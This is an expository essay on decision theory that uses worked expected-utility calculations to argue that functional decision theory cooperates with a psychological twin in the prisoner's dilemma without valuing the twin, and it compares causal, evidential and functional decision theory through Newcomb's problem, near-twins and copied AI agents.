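# Must a decision theory value your twin? Utility functions and functional decision theory in the Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma

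## What a decision theory does and what a utility function does

Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose when she can't be sure what will result. Her choice depends on what she believes, what she wants, and a decision rule, which turns those beliefs and wants into an act. The serious candidates for this rule lead to the same act in most everyday problems, but to different acts in a few. Since Robert Nozick published one of these exceptions in 1969, philosophers have mostly divided between causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a rival to both, functional decision theory (FDT).

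One of their examples is a game against a psychological twin, someone who reasons exactly as the agent does. In separate rooms, each chooses to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets a million dollars, and if both defect, each gets a thousand. Whatever the twin does, the agent gets a thousand dollars more by defecting than by cooperating. A follower of CDT defects, while a follower of FDT cooperates.

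Someone who cared about her twin would also cooperate, and some readers think FDT implies that agents care about their twins. Others answer that a decision rule does not supply values, and that an FDT agent values whatever she valued before she started to deliberate. Judging between these views requires some technical background, most of it older than FDT.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each possible outcome a number for how much the agent wants it, all things considered. The number can reflect her bank balance, her sister's health, or whether she kept a promise, so an agent with a utility function need not be selfish, nor accept utilitarianism, the moral theory that tells people to promote everyone's welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* says that an outcome has to include every consideration that matters to the agent, so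 if she dislikes risk, the risk is part of the outcome and lowers its utility. Likewise, if she hates betraying people, her utility function should give "I got the money by betraying a friend" a lower number than "I got the money".

An act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. The encyclopedia's example has an agent who wants only health, worth 4 to her, and wisdom, worth 8. Some act is equally likely to leave her with both (12), with health alone (4), with wisdom alone (8) or with neither (0). Its expected utility is

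$$0.25 \times 12 + 0.25 \times 4 + 0.25 \times 8 + 0.25 \times 0 = 6.$$

Now suppose she also has a safe option that guarantees health and rules out wisdom. Its expected utility is 4, so she takes the gamble. If wisdom were worth only 2 to her, the gamble's expected utility would drop to 3 and she would choose the safe option. Her beliefs are the same in both cases, and so is her rule of picking the act with the highest expected utility. Her choice changes only because her wants do.

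The rule does not determine whether wisdom *should* be worth 8 or 2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the normative part of the subject as a minimal account of rationality that leaves aside which desires are appropriate.

### The prisoner's dilemma

The twin game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the Rand Corporation in 1950. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor offers each the same deal. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other gets a long sentence. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on minor firearms charges.

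Staying silent counts as cooperating (with the other prisoner, not with the prosecutor) and confessing as defecting. The general form uses four letters. In each cell Row's payoff comes first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | R, R | S, T |
| **Row defects** | T, S | P, P |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S, where the letters stand for temptation, reward, punishment and sucker. If Column cooperates, Row gets T by defecting, which is more than the R from cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets P by defecting, which is more than the S from cooperating. Row does better by defecting in either case, which means that defection *dominates* cooperation. The same is true for Column. So they both defect and get P each, when they could have had R each by cooperating.

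If the letters measure years of freedom, a Tanya who loved Cinque might not want to confess at all. But if they measure utility, they already include her love, and the ordering T > R > P > S means that she prefers to defect against him even after taking that love into account. The players in a prisoner's dilemma needn't be selfish. Two people devoted to different charities can face one. Yudkowsky and Soares note at the start of their paper that their dollar amounts stand for subjective utility. Read strictly, then, the payoffs in their twin game already include any concern the agent has for the twin.

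The dominance argument also has a hidden premise, that the other facts stay fixed whichever option the agent considers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he may as well not study. His argument has the same form as Row's, but it fails because studying makes passing more likely. The premise holds for ordinary prisoners. Twins' choices are linked, although neither causes the other, and decision theories disagree about whether that link undermines the dominance argument in the way that the effect of studying undermines the student's.

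### One formula, two older ways of asking "what if?"

Yudkowsky and Soares start from a formula that all three theories share. The agent should choose the act *a* that maximizes

$$\mathcal{EU}(a) = \sum_{j} P(a \hookrightarrow o_j;\, x)\cdot \mathcal{U}(o_j).$$

Here the $o_j$ are the possible outcomes, $x$ is what the agent has observed so far, and $\mathcal{U}$ is her utility function. The hooked arrow means "if I did this, that would happen", so $P(a \hookrightarrow o_j; x)$ is the probability of outcome $o_j$ in the hypothetical scenario where she does *a*. The health-and-wisdom sum has the same form, since each of its terms is a probability multiplied by a utility.

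Only the arrow in the formula is still open to interpretation, and its meaning differs between the theories. To compare them, Yudkowsky and Soares write all three theories in terms of one variable, $V := \mathcal{U}(\text{Outcome})$, the utility of whatever outcome occurs.

Nozick's puzzle, Newcomb's problem, is a good test because its payoffs are numerical and only one person can gain anything. A transparent box holds \$1,000. An opaque box holds \$1,000,000 if a predictor, who is right 99% of the time, predicted that the agent would take only the opaque box; otherwise it is empty. The predictor has already made her prediction and left. The agent can take the opaque box alone or both boxes. V has four possible values: \$1,001,000 for both boxes with the opaque one full, \$1,000,000 for the full box alone, \$1,000 for both boxes with the opaque one empty, and \$0 for the empty box alone.

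Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news to learn one had chosen. It reads the arrow as ordinary conditional probability:

$$\text{EDT}(P, x) = \underset{a}{\text{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{Obs} = x,\ \text{Act} = a).$$

For each act, the agent adds the information that she did it to her beliefs $P$ and works out the expected value of V. She then chooses the act with the highest result. Learning that she took one box would make her 99% sure that the opaque box was full, for an expected \$990,000. Learning that she took both would make her 99% sure that it was empty, for an expected \$11,000, so she takes one box.

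Causal decision theorists object that an agent shouldn't choose an action because it would be good news. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the objection with someone choosing between a \$1 bill and a \$100 bill. If you learned that she took the \$1, you might infer that she had a good reason, such as a man offering \$1,000 for \$1 bills. But taking the \$1 would not make such a man appear, and she would be \$99 poorer than if she had taken the \$100.

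So CDT recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility:

$$\text{CDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\text{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{do}(\text{Act} = a),\ \text{Obs} = x).$$

The new symbol $G$ is a graph of what causes what. The "do" operator, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sets the act directly, updates everything causally downstream of it, and leaves everything else unchanged. The contents of the opaque box are not downstream of the act, so if the agent thinks the box is full with probability $p$, that probability stays at $p$ whichever act she imagines. One box is then worth $1{,}000{,}000p$ and two boxes are worth $1{,}000{,}000p + 1{,}000$, so she takes both. This is the dominance argument again, but its premise that the other facts stay fixed is now part of the rule.

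### Subjunctive dependence and FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares think that both rules mishandle a particular kind of link, such as the one between two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that are each working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, and they may work quite differently inside, but anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure that the other shows it too. And if you imagine the sum having a different answer, it would be odd to imagine only one calculator showing it.

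They call this relation *subjunctive dependence*. It holds between two systems that compute the same function, so that both would differ if the function's output differed. The systems don't need a shared history. A calculator built by aliens who discovered arithmetic independently would also show 7336. Subjunctive dependence is also different from mere correlation. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, choosing a green one in Paris would not have changed the one in Tokyo. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a clerk who copies down the Paris calculator's display would have written something else if the display had been different. A cosmic ray can always flip a digit, but such errors only weaken the relation and don't abolish it.

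People can also be related in this way if they decide by the same procedure. *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper on FDT, applies the idea to twins. The agent and her twin run the same algorithm, so when an FDT agent imagines her own output being different, she imagines her twin's being different too.

FDT recommends choosing the output of one's decision function that would lead to the best outcome, counting everything that depends on that output. As an equation:

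$$\text{FDT}(P, G, x) = \underset{a}{\text{argmax}}\ \mathbb{E}(V \mid \text{do}(\text{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{x}) = a)).$$

This equation is close to CDT's, with two differences. The graph $G$ records logical and mathematical dependence as well as causal dependence. An FDT agent also sets a variable for what her decision function outputs, given her beliefs, her graph and her observations, whereas a CDT agent sets a variable for her physical act. The underlining marks the name of the FDT agent's variable inside her own model of the world. Everything that depends on the output changes with it, including an accurate prediction of it.

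In Newcomb's problem the FDT agent therefore imagines the box as probably full when she imagines taking it alone, and as probably empty when she imagines taking both:

| Decision rule | Expected V, one box | Expected V, both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | \$990,000 | \$11,000 | one box |
| CDT | \$1,000,000 × *p* | \$1,000,000 × *p* + \$1,000 | both boxes |
| FDT | \$990,000 | \$11,000 | one box |

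All three rows use the same four values of V. The three agents want the same thing equally strongly, but they disagree about which probabilities to multiply those values by. The FDT agent's choice would be hard to explain by concern for someone else, because the predictor gains nothing whichever way she chooses.

FDT agrees with EDT here, but not in every problem. The smoking lesion problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. EDT, in its standard formulation, recommends not smoking, because smoking would be evidence that the agent has the lesion. CDT and FDT recommend smoking, because the cancer doesn't depend on the agent's act or on her decision function.

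In the smoking lesion problem, Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent one of two utility functions, depending on whether she has the lesion. One values smoking at \$1,000 and the other at minus \$1. They run the same FDT rule on each, and the agent smokes with the first and refrains with the second. The preference about smoking is therefore in the utility function, and FDT itself contains none. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the problem badly confused, partly because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires, but this objection to the story doesn't affect either calculation.

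FDT also differs from CDT in how it treats what the agent has already observed. Like its forerunner, updateless decision theory (UDT), FDT picks the policy that is best as judged before any observation. This difference doesn't affect the basic twin game, because neither player observes anything before choosing.

The FDT equation has a serious gap. If a function outputs "cooperate" on a given input, it does so necessarily, just as 6288 + 1048 is necessarily 7336. To weigh defecting, the agent has to imagine something logically impossible and then work out what else would be different, and there is no agreed account of how to do that. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that someone must supply their equation with the graph of dependencies, and they call finding those dependencies perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT. Two years earlier, in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015),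 Soares and Fallenstein had doubted whether questions of this kind are even meaningful. *Operationalizing FDT*, a later attempt at a definition, still begins with an intuitive guess at the graph.

Critics consider this gap fatal to FDT. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, an essay on Substack, argues that if no fact settles how other functions would differ in a world where mine did, then FDT recommends nothing. The objection is strong when the other player is only similar to the agent, such as a brother, but much weaker when the other player is an exact twin. A footnote in the essay makes an exception for algorithms whose outputs correlate perfectly. In either case, the gap concerns the arrow in the general formula, so a better account of the arrow would change the probabilities but not $\mathcal{U}$.

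### The separation thesis

The idea that these theories share a view of value and differ over something else is older than FDT. In a 1999 passage that Yudkowsky and Soares quote, James Joyce, a leading causal decision theorist, writes that decision theories "should not be seen as offering competing theories of value". On Joyce's account, they disagree about the epistemic perspective from which an agent should evaluate her possible acts, meaning the beliefs she should consult when she supposes that she performs one. We can call this view the separation thesis: the utility function settles how good each outcome is, and the decision rule settles only which outcomes the agent should associate with which act.

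Joyce backed the remark with a theorem. If an agent's preferences and beliefs meet certain conditions, the agent can be represented as maximizing expected utility, and the theorem yields either EDT or CDT depending on how one interprets the probabilities. Joyce was writing about those two theories. Yudkowsky and Soares extended the point to FDT, arguing that it interprets the probabilities in a new way. The extension looks right for the form of the equations, but nobody can check that FDT's probabilities meet the theorem's conditions until someone properly specifies how to imagine a function with a different output.

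Philosophers with no stake in FDT describe the older theories in the same way. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who distinguished causal from evidential decision theory in 1978, computed two scores for an act, both using a single measure of how desirable the fully described outcomes are. In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment gives the agent one value function over possible worlds. On his account, the theories disagree about which probabilities she should use when she supposes that she performs an act. Kment's own hybrid of CDT and EDT also leaves the value function unchanged.

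The thesis is about outcomes, though it can easily be mistaken for a claim about acts. The theories do assign different values to acts. In the table above, taking one box beats taking both by \$979,000 under FDT and loses by \$1,000 under CDT. An FDT agent can thus rate cooperation far above defection without placing any value on her twin's good fortune. Some causal decision theorists, including Paul Weirich, want a causally sensitive utility for the combination of an act and a state of the world. That refinement matters when outcomes are described coarsely. Once each description includes everything the agent cares about, the formula can use one utility per outcome, and the thesis applies without complication.

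A harder question is what utilities are. On one view, they are real degrees of desire, which a person has whether or not she ever acts on them. On another, they are just the numbers that make her choices fit the expected-utility formula. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses an example about probability to show how far such fitted numbers can differ from a person's real attitudes. A man who is confused about betting bets as if a coin had a 60% chance of landing heads, although his evidence has led him to believe that the chance is 40%, so the number that fits his bets misstates his opinion.

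The same thing can happen with concern for a twin. Suppose an onlooker sees a woman cooperate in the twin game and assumes that she follows CDT. This onlooker can explain her choice only by crediting her with some concern for the twin. An onlooker who assumes that she follows FDT can explain it just as well with an own-money utility, a utility function that counts only the money she herself receives. One act of cooperation can't settle which onlooker is right, but their predictions will differ if somebody changes only what she wants, or cuts only the link between her decision and the other player's.

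## Twins who each want only their own money

In 2023, users of LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the debate about FDT, argued over whether FDT and CDT differ only in values. One commenter suggested framing the difference, in the cases under discussion, as a difference in preferences. An "FDT" agent would value all copies of herself equally, while a "CDT" agent would care only about the copy she finds herself to be. If so, the commenter thought, the dispute over which is more rational is mostly about words.

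Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, called this a fair point. Another user, Heighn, disagreed entirely, writing in *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies* that FDT doesn't value anything in itself and that the values have to come from a utility function. Heighn's example was the twin game with prison sentences instead of money. The agent doesn't value her twin at all and just wants to go home as soon as possible. FDT only adds the recognition that her twin will decide as she does, which affects her own time in prison.

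The commenter conceded most of the point, replying that the framing reproduced the way people usually argue that FDT and CDT agents act but was "actually orthogonal to decision theory per se". The commenter had also meant it for other cases, where one copy makes itself worse off to benefit the rest, and agreed that the twin game was a stronger case for FDT. So by the end, neither was claiming that an FDT agent cooperates out of concern for her twin. They may both be wrong, but the game is simple enough to work through.

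### The sums

Here are the payoffs in full, with the agent's money first in each cell:

| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | \$1,000,000, \$1,000,000 | \$0, \$1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | \$1,001,000, \$0 | \$1,000, \$1,000 |

With own-money utility, V is the first number in each cell. The twin has the same kind of utility function, but hers is the second number. The two reason identically but want different things, because each wants the money in her own account.

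The agent gets \$1,000,000 if her twin cooperates, plus \$1,000 if she defects.

Take CDT first. Let $q$ be the agent's probability that her twin will cooperate. Nothing she does has any causal effect on the twin, so $q$ is the same in both sums:

$$\mathcal{EU}(\text{cooperate}) = 1{,}000{,}000q + 0(1-q) = 1{,}000{,}000q$$

$$\mathcal{EU}(\text{defect}) = 1{,}001{,}000q + 1{,}000(1-q) = 1{,}000{,}000q + 1{,}000$$

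Defecting has an expected payoff \$1,000 higher than cooperating, whatever $q$ is. If she thinks her twin is as likely to cooperate as not, she expects \$501,000 from defecting and \$500,000 from cooperating. But a CDT agent who knows that she follows CDT can predict that her twin will defect too, so $q$ should fall to about zero, and the expected payoffs become roughly \$1,000 for defecting and nothing for cooperating. Both twins defect, and she gets \$1,000.

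An EDT agent asks how much money she would expect if she learned that she had cooperated. Her twin always makes the same choice, so this would also be the news that her twin had cooperated:

$$\mathcal{EU}(\text{cooperate}) = 1 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0 \times 0 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

$$\mathcal{EU}(\text{defect}) = 0 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 1 \times 1{,}000 = 1{,}000$$

The EDT agent cooperates, with one possible exception. If she is already certain she will defect, cooperating has probability zero, and the usual formula for conditional probability requires dividing by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares have EDT ignore any act with probability zero, so she would defect. They conclude that extreme prior beliefs can make an EDT agent do anything. Schwarz, a decision theorist who refereed their paper for a journal, objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that many theorists allow conditional probabilities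 in such cases. If Schwarz is right, the exception disappears.

An FDT agent sets the output of the decision function that she and her twin both compute. If she sets it to "cooperate", both cooperate and she gets \$1,000,000. If she sets it to "defect", both defect and she gets \$1,000. EDT gives the same figures, but Heighn (2022) points out in the wiki entry *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma* that its reasoning is very different. The EDT agent counts on her twin's cooperation because her own choice is evidence of it, while the FDT agent counts on it because one computation produces both choices. The FDT agent also has no trouble with choices that have probability zero, because she sets the output instead of conditioning on it.

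| Decision rule | Expected V, cooperate | Expected V, defect | Choice | Money she gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | \$1,000,000 × *q* | \$1,000,000 × *q* + \$1,000 | defect | \$1,000 |
| EDT | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 | cooperate | \$1,000,000 |
| FDT | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 | cooperate | \$1,000,000 |

None of these calculations used the second number in any cell, which is the twin's payoff. The FDT agent hopes her twin will cooperate only because that is worth a million dollars to her. She doesn't value what the twin's cooperation does for the twin.

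The FDT agent in the original paper gives the same reason. She compares the two outcomes and notes that she would be "personally better off" if both cooperated. The paper's dollar figures stand for subjective utility, so the \$1,000,000 would already include any concern she had for her twin, and FDT adds no extra concern for people who reason as she does.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* describes the game by how each player ranks the outcomes, without dollar amounts. The agent's favourite outcome is "I defect and she cooperates", which her twin ranks last. Someone who cared much about her twin probably wouldn't rank that outcome first. FDT still recommends that the agent cooperate, because two exact twins can't produce her favourite outcome.

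### How alike the twins have to be

Nobody has an exact psychological twin, but the result still holds if the twins differ slightly. As with the calculators, small differences only weaken the dependence between their choices, and in this game a weak dependence is enough.

Let $m$ be the probability that the twin's choice matches the agent's, and assume for now that it is the same whichever act she chooses. Then

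$$\mathcal{EU}(\text{cooperate}) = 1{,}000{,}000m$$

$$\mathcal{EU}(\text{defect}) = 1{,}000m + 1{,}001{,}000(1-m) = 1{,}001{,}000 - 1{,}000{,}000m$$

Cooperating is better when $2{,}000{,}000m > 1{,}001{,}000$, that is, when $m > 0.5005$, so the other player only has to match her choice slightly more than half the time.

It is easier to see why if we switch from $m$ to the strength of dependence, $r = 2m - 1$. The advantage of cooperating is then

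$$\mathcal{EU}(\text{cooperate}) - \mathcal{EU}(\text{defect}) = 1{,}000{,}000r - 1{,}000.$$

The twin cooperates with probability $m$ if the agent does and with probability $1 - m$ if she doesn't. The difference between these probabilities is $r$. By cooperating, the agent gives up a certain \$1,000 but raises her chance of \$1,000,000 by $r$, which is a good trade whenever $r$ is more than 0.001.

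The same relation between $m$ and $r$ holds if the other player computes exactly what the agent computes with probability $r$ and otherwise flips a fair coin. The coin matches the agent's choice half the time, so $m = r + (1-r)/2$. For cooperation to earn the agent more than defection, the other player needs to compute what the agent computes in only just over one game in a thousand.

| Match probability *m* | Strength of dependence *r* | Expected V, cooperate | Expected V, defect | Better act |
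|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000 | cooperate |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | \$990,000 | \$11,000 | cooperate |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | \$750,000 | \$251,000 | cooperate |
| 0.51 | 0.02 | \$510,000 | \$491,000 | cooperate |
| 0.5005 | 0.001 | \$500,500 | \$500,500 | tie |
| 0.5 | 0 | \$500,000 | \$501,000 | defect |

An FDT agent who wants only its own money cooperates with the other player in the top row but not in the bottom row, even though she has just as much to gain or lose there.

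The figure of 0.5005 is older than FDT. Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, derived it without assuming that a match is equally likely after either act. Lewis averaged the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent does and the probability that the other player defects if the agent does. Under EDT, cooperating has the higher expected value when this average is above 0.5005. If, for example, the other player cooperates 90% of the time when the agent cooperates and 80% of the time when she defects, the average is (0.9 + 0.2)/2, or 0.55. Cooperating then has an expected value of \$900,000, and defecting \$801,000.

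The threshold is low because a million is much more than a thousand. As Lewis notes, the gap may be smaller in value than in dollars, since people tend to get less from each extra dollar as they get richer. If the million were worth only a hundred times as much to the agent as the thousand, $r$ would have to exceed 0.01.

Other payoffs make a much bigger difference. In Schwarz's version of the game, the police have arrested a woman called Twinky and her clone. If both confess, each gets five years in prison, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. If every year is equally bad, Twinky can expect $10 - 9m$ years if she stays silent and $5m$ years if she confesses. Silence is better only when $m$ is above 10/14, or about 0.71 ($r$ above about 0.43). So a sister who matched her 60% of the time would be similar enough for the million-dollar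 game but not for this one.

EDT and FDT can also disagree about what $m$ is. An EDT agent counts all the evidence her choice gives about the other player's choice, while an FDT agent counts only the part that depends on the output of her decision function. If two players often match only because the same upbringing made both trusting, the upbringing is like the lesion in the smoking problem. An EDT agent may take it into account if she doesn't already know how trusting she is, but an FDT agent will leave it out.

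### The case for defecting

Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are a single problem. He thought defecting was rational, and called it "ratting" for that reason.

In Lewis's version of the dilemma, each prisoner can take or leave a transparent box containing \$1,000. Each also gets \$1,000,000 if and only if the other leaves his thousand. Yudkowsky and Soares use the same payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, too, a player can take or leave a thousand dollars, and whether he gets a million is causally independent of what he does. The only apparent difference is that the million depends on a prediction about him rather than on what someone else does.

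Lewis removes that difference in stages. The prediction needn't come before the choice, so long as the choice can't affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction, either. The million only has to depend on some process that *could* support one. The best example is a simulation, in which a replica of the player is put in a replica of his predicament to see whether it takes its thousand. The most readily available replica is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. He may be a poor replica, but even a poor one can exceed the threshold of 0.5005.

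In Newcomb's problem, only the player stands to win or lose anything. Lewis gets from there to the twin game without changing what the player wants or how much he can win. So someone who can take one box purely for the money can also cooperate with a replica purely for the money. Lewis describes people who do this because they believe, justifiably in his view, that if they don't rat, their like-thinking partners probably won't rat on them. He explains their choice by what they expect to get and never mentions affection.

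Lewis still thinks they are wrong. In his view each prisoner should rat, however similar the two are and however sure they are of deciding alike. Whether or not the other prisoner rats, a prisoner who rats ends up a thousand dollars richer than if he hadn't.

Schwarz takes the same side forty years later, and stipulates that neither Twinky nor her clone cares what happens to the other. Confessing saves Twinky one year if the clone stays silent and five if the clone confesses. Schwarz calls FDT's advice to stay silent "insane", then immediately concedes that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises. (He would rather get cooperation by giving agents different wants than by giving them a different decision rule.)

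Defenders of FDT often reply that their agents end up better off. In the comments under his critique, Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better than purely selfish CDT agents on average across a population. If the advantage shows up among purely selfish agents, it can't come from concern for others. But Schwarz doesn't think this advantage settles which choice is rational. He would prefer to give both kinds of agent the same decision problems, however those problems came about, and compare how they do. He thinks selfish CDT agents generally do better in that comparison.

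An older post, Schwarz, in *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem*, shows how the comparison works. Two players each have a closed box. A coin toss has decided whether both boxes contain \$60 or both are empty. A player who opens a full box keeps the money. A player who opens an empty one pays \$40, and she pays another \$40 if the other player opens an empty one as well. Her expected winnings are:

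| | Other leaves box shut | Other opens box |
|---|---|---|
| **She leaves her box shut** | \$0 | –\$20 |
| **She opens her box** | \$10 | –\$10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma in which opening the box is defecting. A player facing her clone opens the box if she follows CDT and can expect to lose \$10, whereas if she follows EDT she leaves it shut and can expect to break even. Schwarz answers that EDT players do better only because they get EDT players as partners. A CDT player can expect to win \$10 if her partner leaves the box shut. If her partner is another CDT player, she can expect to lose \$10, but leaving her own box shut would raise her expected loss to \$20.

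That is a good answer if we should hold the partner's choice fixed while we ask how the player could have done better. CDT and FDT disagree about whether to do that when the partner is an exact clone. An FDT agent doesn't have to reject dominance reasoning, since Yudkowsky and Soares give their theory its own dominance principle. Exact twins can reach only two of the four cells in the payoff table, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and mutual cooperation is better for the player. The two theories disagree about which cells to compare, but both take the numbers in the cells from the same own-money utility function.

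### Twins made of software

Joe Carlsmith describes a version of the game that makes it as hard as possible to treat the other player's choice as fixed. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* found this version convincing evidence that something is wrong with CDT, which is a narrower claim than saying FDT is right.

The player is a deterministic AI system that wants money for itself and doesn't care about copies of itself. Someone makes a perfect copy of it, moves the copy far away, and feeds both exactly the same inputs. Each can either send the other \$1,000,000 or take \$1,000 for itself. The payoffs are the same as in the twin game, but these twins can't differ in mood or memory. Unless one malfunctions, they must logically make the same choice.

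Carlsmith gives each twin a whiteboard. Whatever one writes on its board, the other writes too. If they were offered ten million dollars to make the boards different, they would fail, however hard they tried. Carlsmith argues that each in effect controls what the other writes and which button the other presses, even if they are too far apart for a signal to travel between them in time.

He also objects to CDT's arithmetic. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that its copy will defect. CDT then values cooperation at \$10,000, a 1% chance of a million. But the AI shouldn't expect \$10,000 from cooperating, because if it cooperates, so will its copy, and the AI will get the million.

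A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and still defect. Lewis had already granted that the prisoners might be certain that they would decide alike. The \$10,000 is the answer to a different question, which is how much the AI would get by cooperating if its copy did whatever it was going to do anyway. A friend who could see the copy's choice would tell the AI, whatever that choice was, that it would be a thousand dollars richer if it defected.

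Still, that answer is harder to accept when the twins are software. To follow the friend's advice, we have to imagine the AI defecting while its copy cooperates, although both run the same program on the same inputs. Schwarz denies that CDT requires us to imagine something impossible. He says that when we ask what would happen if someone took one box, we imagine her decision function producing that choice. With ordinary people, this is a small change to one person. With Carlsmith's copies, we would have to change one machine and not its duplicate, as if only the first had a glitch, and the story rules out glitches. CDT can still give a verdict, but it does so by comparing the AI's real prospects with those of a malfunctioning machine.

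Leslie (1991) used a similar argument against Lewis well before FDT existed. He imagines having an exact double in another half of the universe, who throws a stone whenever he does. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" the double's throw, and considers it as good as true causation for getting things done. If he wants a bird killed over there, he can throw a stone in the right way over here. He complains that Lewis does not yield to the force of his own points. In this example, Leslie throws the stone because he wants the bird dead, not out of kindness to the double.

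### Twins who cut different corners

FDT handles exact copies easily, but it has more trouble with two agents who both try to follow the theory and do so slightly differently. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, an online essay, argues that under the standard definition of FDT, these agents will defect against each other.

The argument starts from the fact that no real agent can do FDT's calculations in full. She has to take shortcuts, such as estimating an expected utility from a random sample of possibilities or using a rule of thumb when planning gets too complicated. Another agent with more computing power or different habits will take other shortcuts. The two agents then compute different functions, even though both approximate the same ideal.

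In the graph, the ideal theory is at the top, with an arrow to each agent's approximation, and each approximation has an arrow to its owner's act. When the first agent sets the output of her own approximation to "cooperate", this changes her own act but not the ideal theory or the second agent's act. Defecting therefore earns her an extra thousand dollars whatever the second agent does, so she defects for the same reason a CDT agent does.

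The essay's remedy is for the agent to ask what she would believe if she learned that her output was "cooperate", rather than supposing that she sets it. Learning this would give her some evidence about what the ideal theory recommends, and therefore about what the other approximation recommends. If the two approximations are similar enough, she cooperates. This version of FDT uses conditional probability, as EDT does, but still focuses on algorithms.

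The essay is about which version of FDT to prefer, but it also bears on whether FDT makes agents care about their twins. Two agents can have the same own-money utility function and face the same near-twin, yet one defects and the other cooperates because they use different versions of FDT. If concern for one's twin came with FDT, it would be odd for that concern to depend on whether the theory uses an intervention or a conditional probability.

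One reply on FDT's behalf is that the two agents might happen to use the same approximation. The essay answers that there are so many possible approximations, perhaps infinitely many, that the chance of this is too small. But how small is too small depends on the stakes. To cooperate in the million-dollar game, the agent has to think there is more than one chance in a thousand that her output also fixes the other player's. That might be realistic if the players are slightly different copies of one program, but it might be hopeless if rival developers wrote them. With Twinky's prison sentences, the chance might be too small even for the copies.

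Another reply is that agents don't need shortcuts for a problem this simple, so both might follow the ideal theory exactly here and approximate it elsewhere. The essay treats the shared function as an enormous table of recommendations for every situation, so it objects that both agents would have to draw the line between easy and hard problems in exactly the same place. This looks too strict, because Yudkowsky and Soares's equation sets the output for only one set of inputs. But those inputs include the agent's beliefs and her graph of what depends on what, and two real people will never have identical beliefs, so FDT still needs an account of which differences in belief matter.

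The essay also considers agents who know that both approximations derive from the same ideal and therefore reason as though they were setting the ideal's output. Two such agents would cooperate. The essay leaves open whether either would really be affecting the other or both would just be pretending to. If they were pretending, it is hard to see why they shouldn't defect.

Some differences between twins seem harmless. A commenter on *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* imagines sitting in a red room while his twin sits in a blue one. The two run the same program, but in programming languages that swap upper-case and lower-case letters. If FDT cooperates in the red room, then swapping "red" and "blue" throughout the complete record of that computation gives another valid computation, in which FDT cooperates in the blue room. Translating the program from one language to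 the other doesn't change what it does. The same reasoning applies if FDT defects, so the commenter can conclude that his twin will make the same choice he does, without relying on statistics about similar people.

The same trick doesn't work for twins who take different shortcuts, because relabelling can't turn one computation into the other. Slightly unequal payoffs cause a milder version of the problem, because they put the two players in different situations. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* suggests that ideal agents could solve this by choosing a policy of cooperating as player one and as player two before considering which player they are. It suggests that this probably wouldn't work for agents who approximate.

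People sympathetic to FDT disagree about how much of this they can fix. A commenter on *Stop Doing Decision Theory Without Metaphysics* predicts that even a full solution to the puzzle about impossible suppositions, in the form the 2017 paper requires, would yield only a "Self-FDT". Its followers could rely on cooperating only with copies identical down to the source code.

*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* criticizes FDT more harshly when the twins are merely similar. The author can make sense of being, say, 80% confident that his twin will cooperate if he does, but not of a further fact about how strongly the two algorithms are linked. If he is right, an EDT agent facing a near-twin can work out her $r$ and compare it with 0.001, but an FDT agent has no number to compare, so she wouldn't know which act her theory recommends even if she knew exactly how much she wanted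 each outcome.

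## Twins who care about each other

A player who cares enough about her twin can follow CDT, treat the twin's choice as settled, and still cooperate because doing so benefits the twin. She needs no theory of what links their choices. Schwarz writes that if he wanted to design a successful agent for a world like ours, he would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. He connects this idea with evolutionary accounts of cooperation.

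His example is Twinky and her clone, whose possible sentences in years are as follows, with Twinky's first:

| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Twinky stays silent** | 1, 1 | 10, 0 |
| **Twinky confesses** | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

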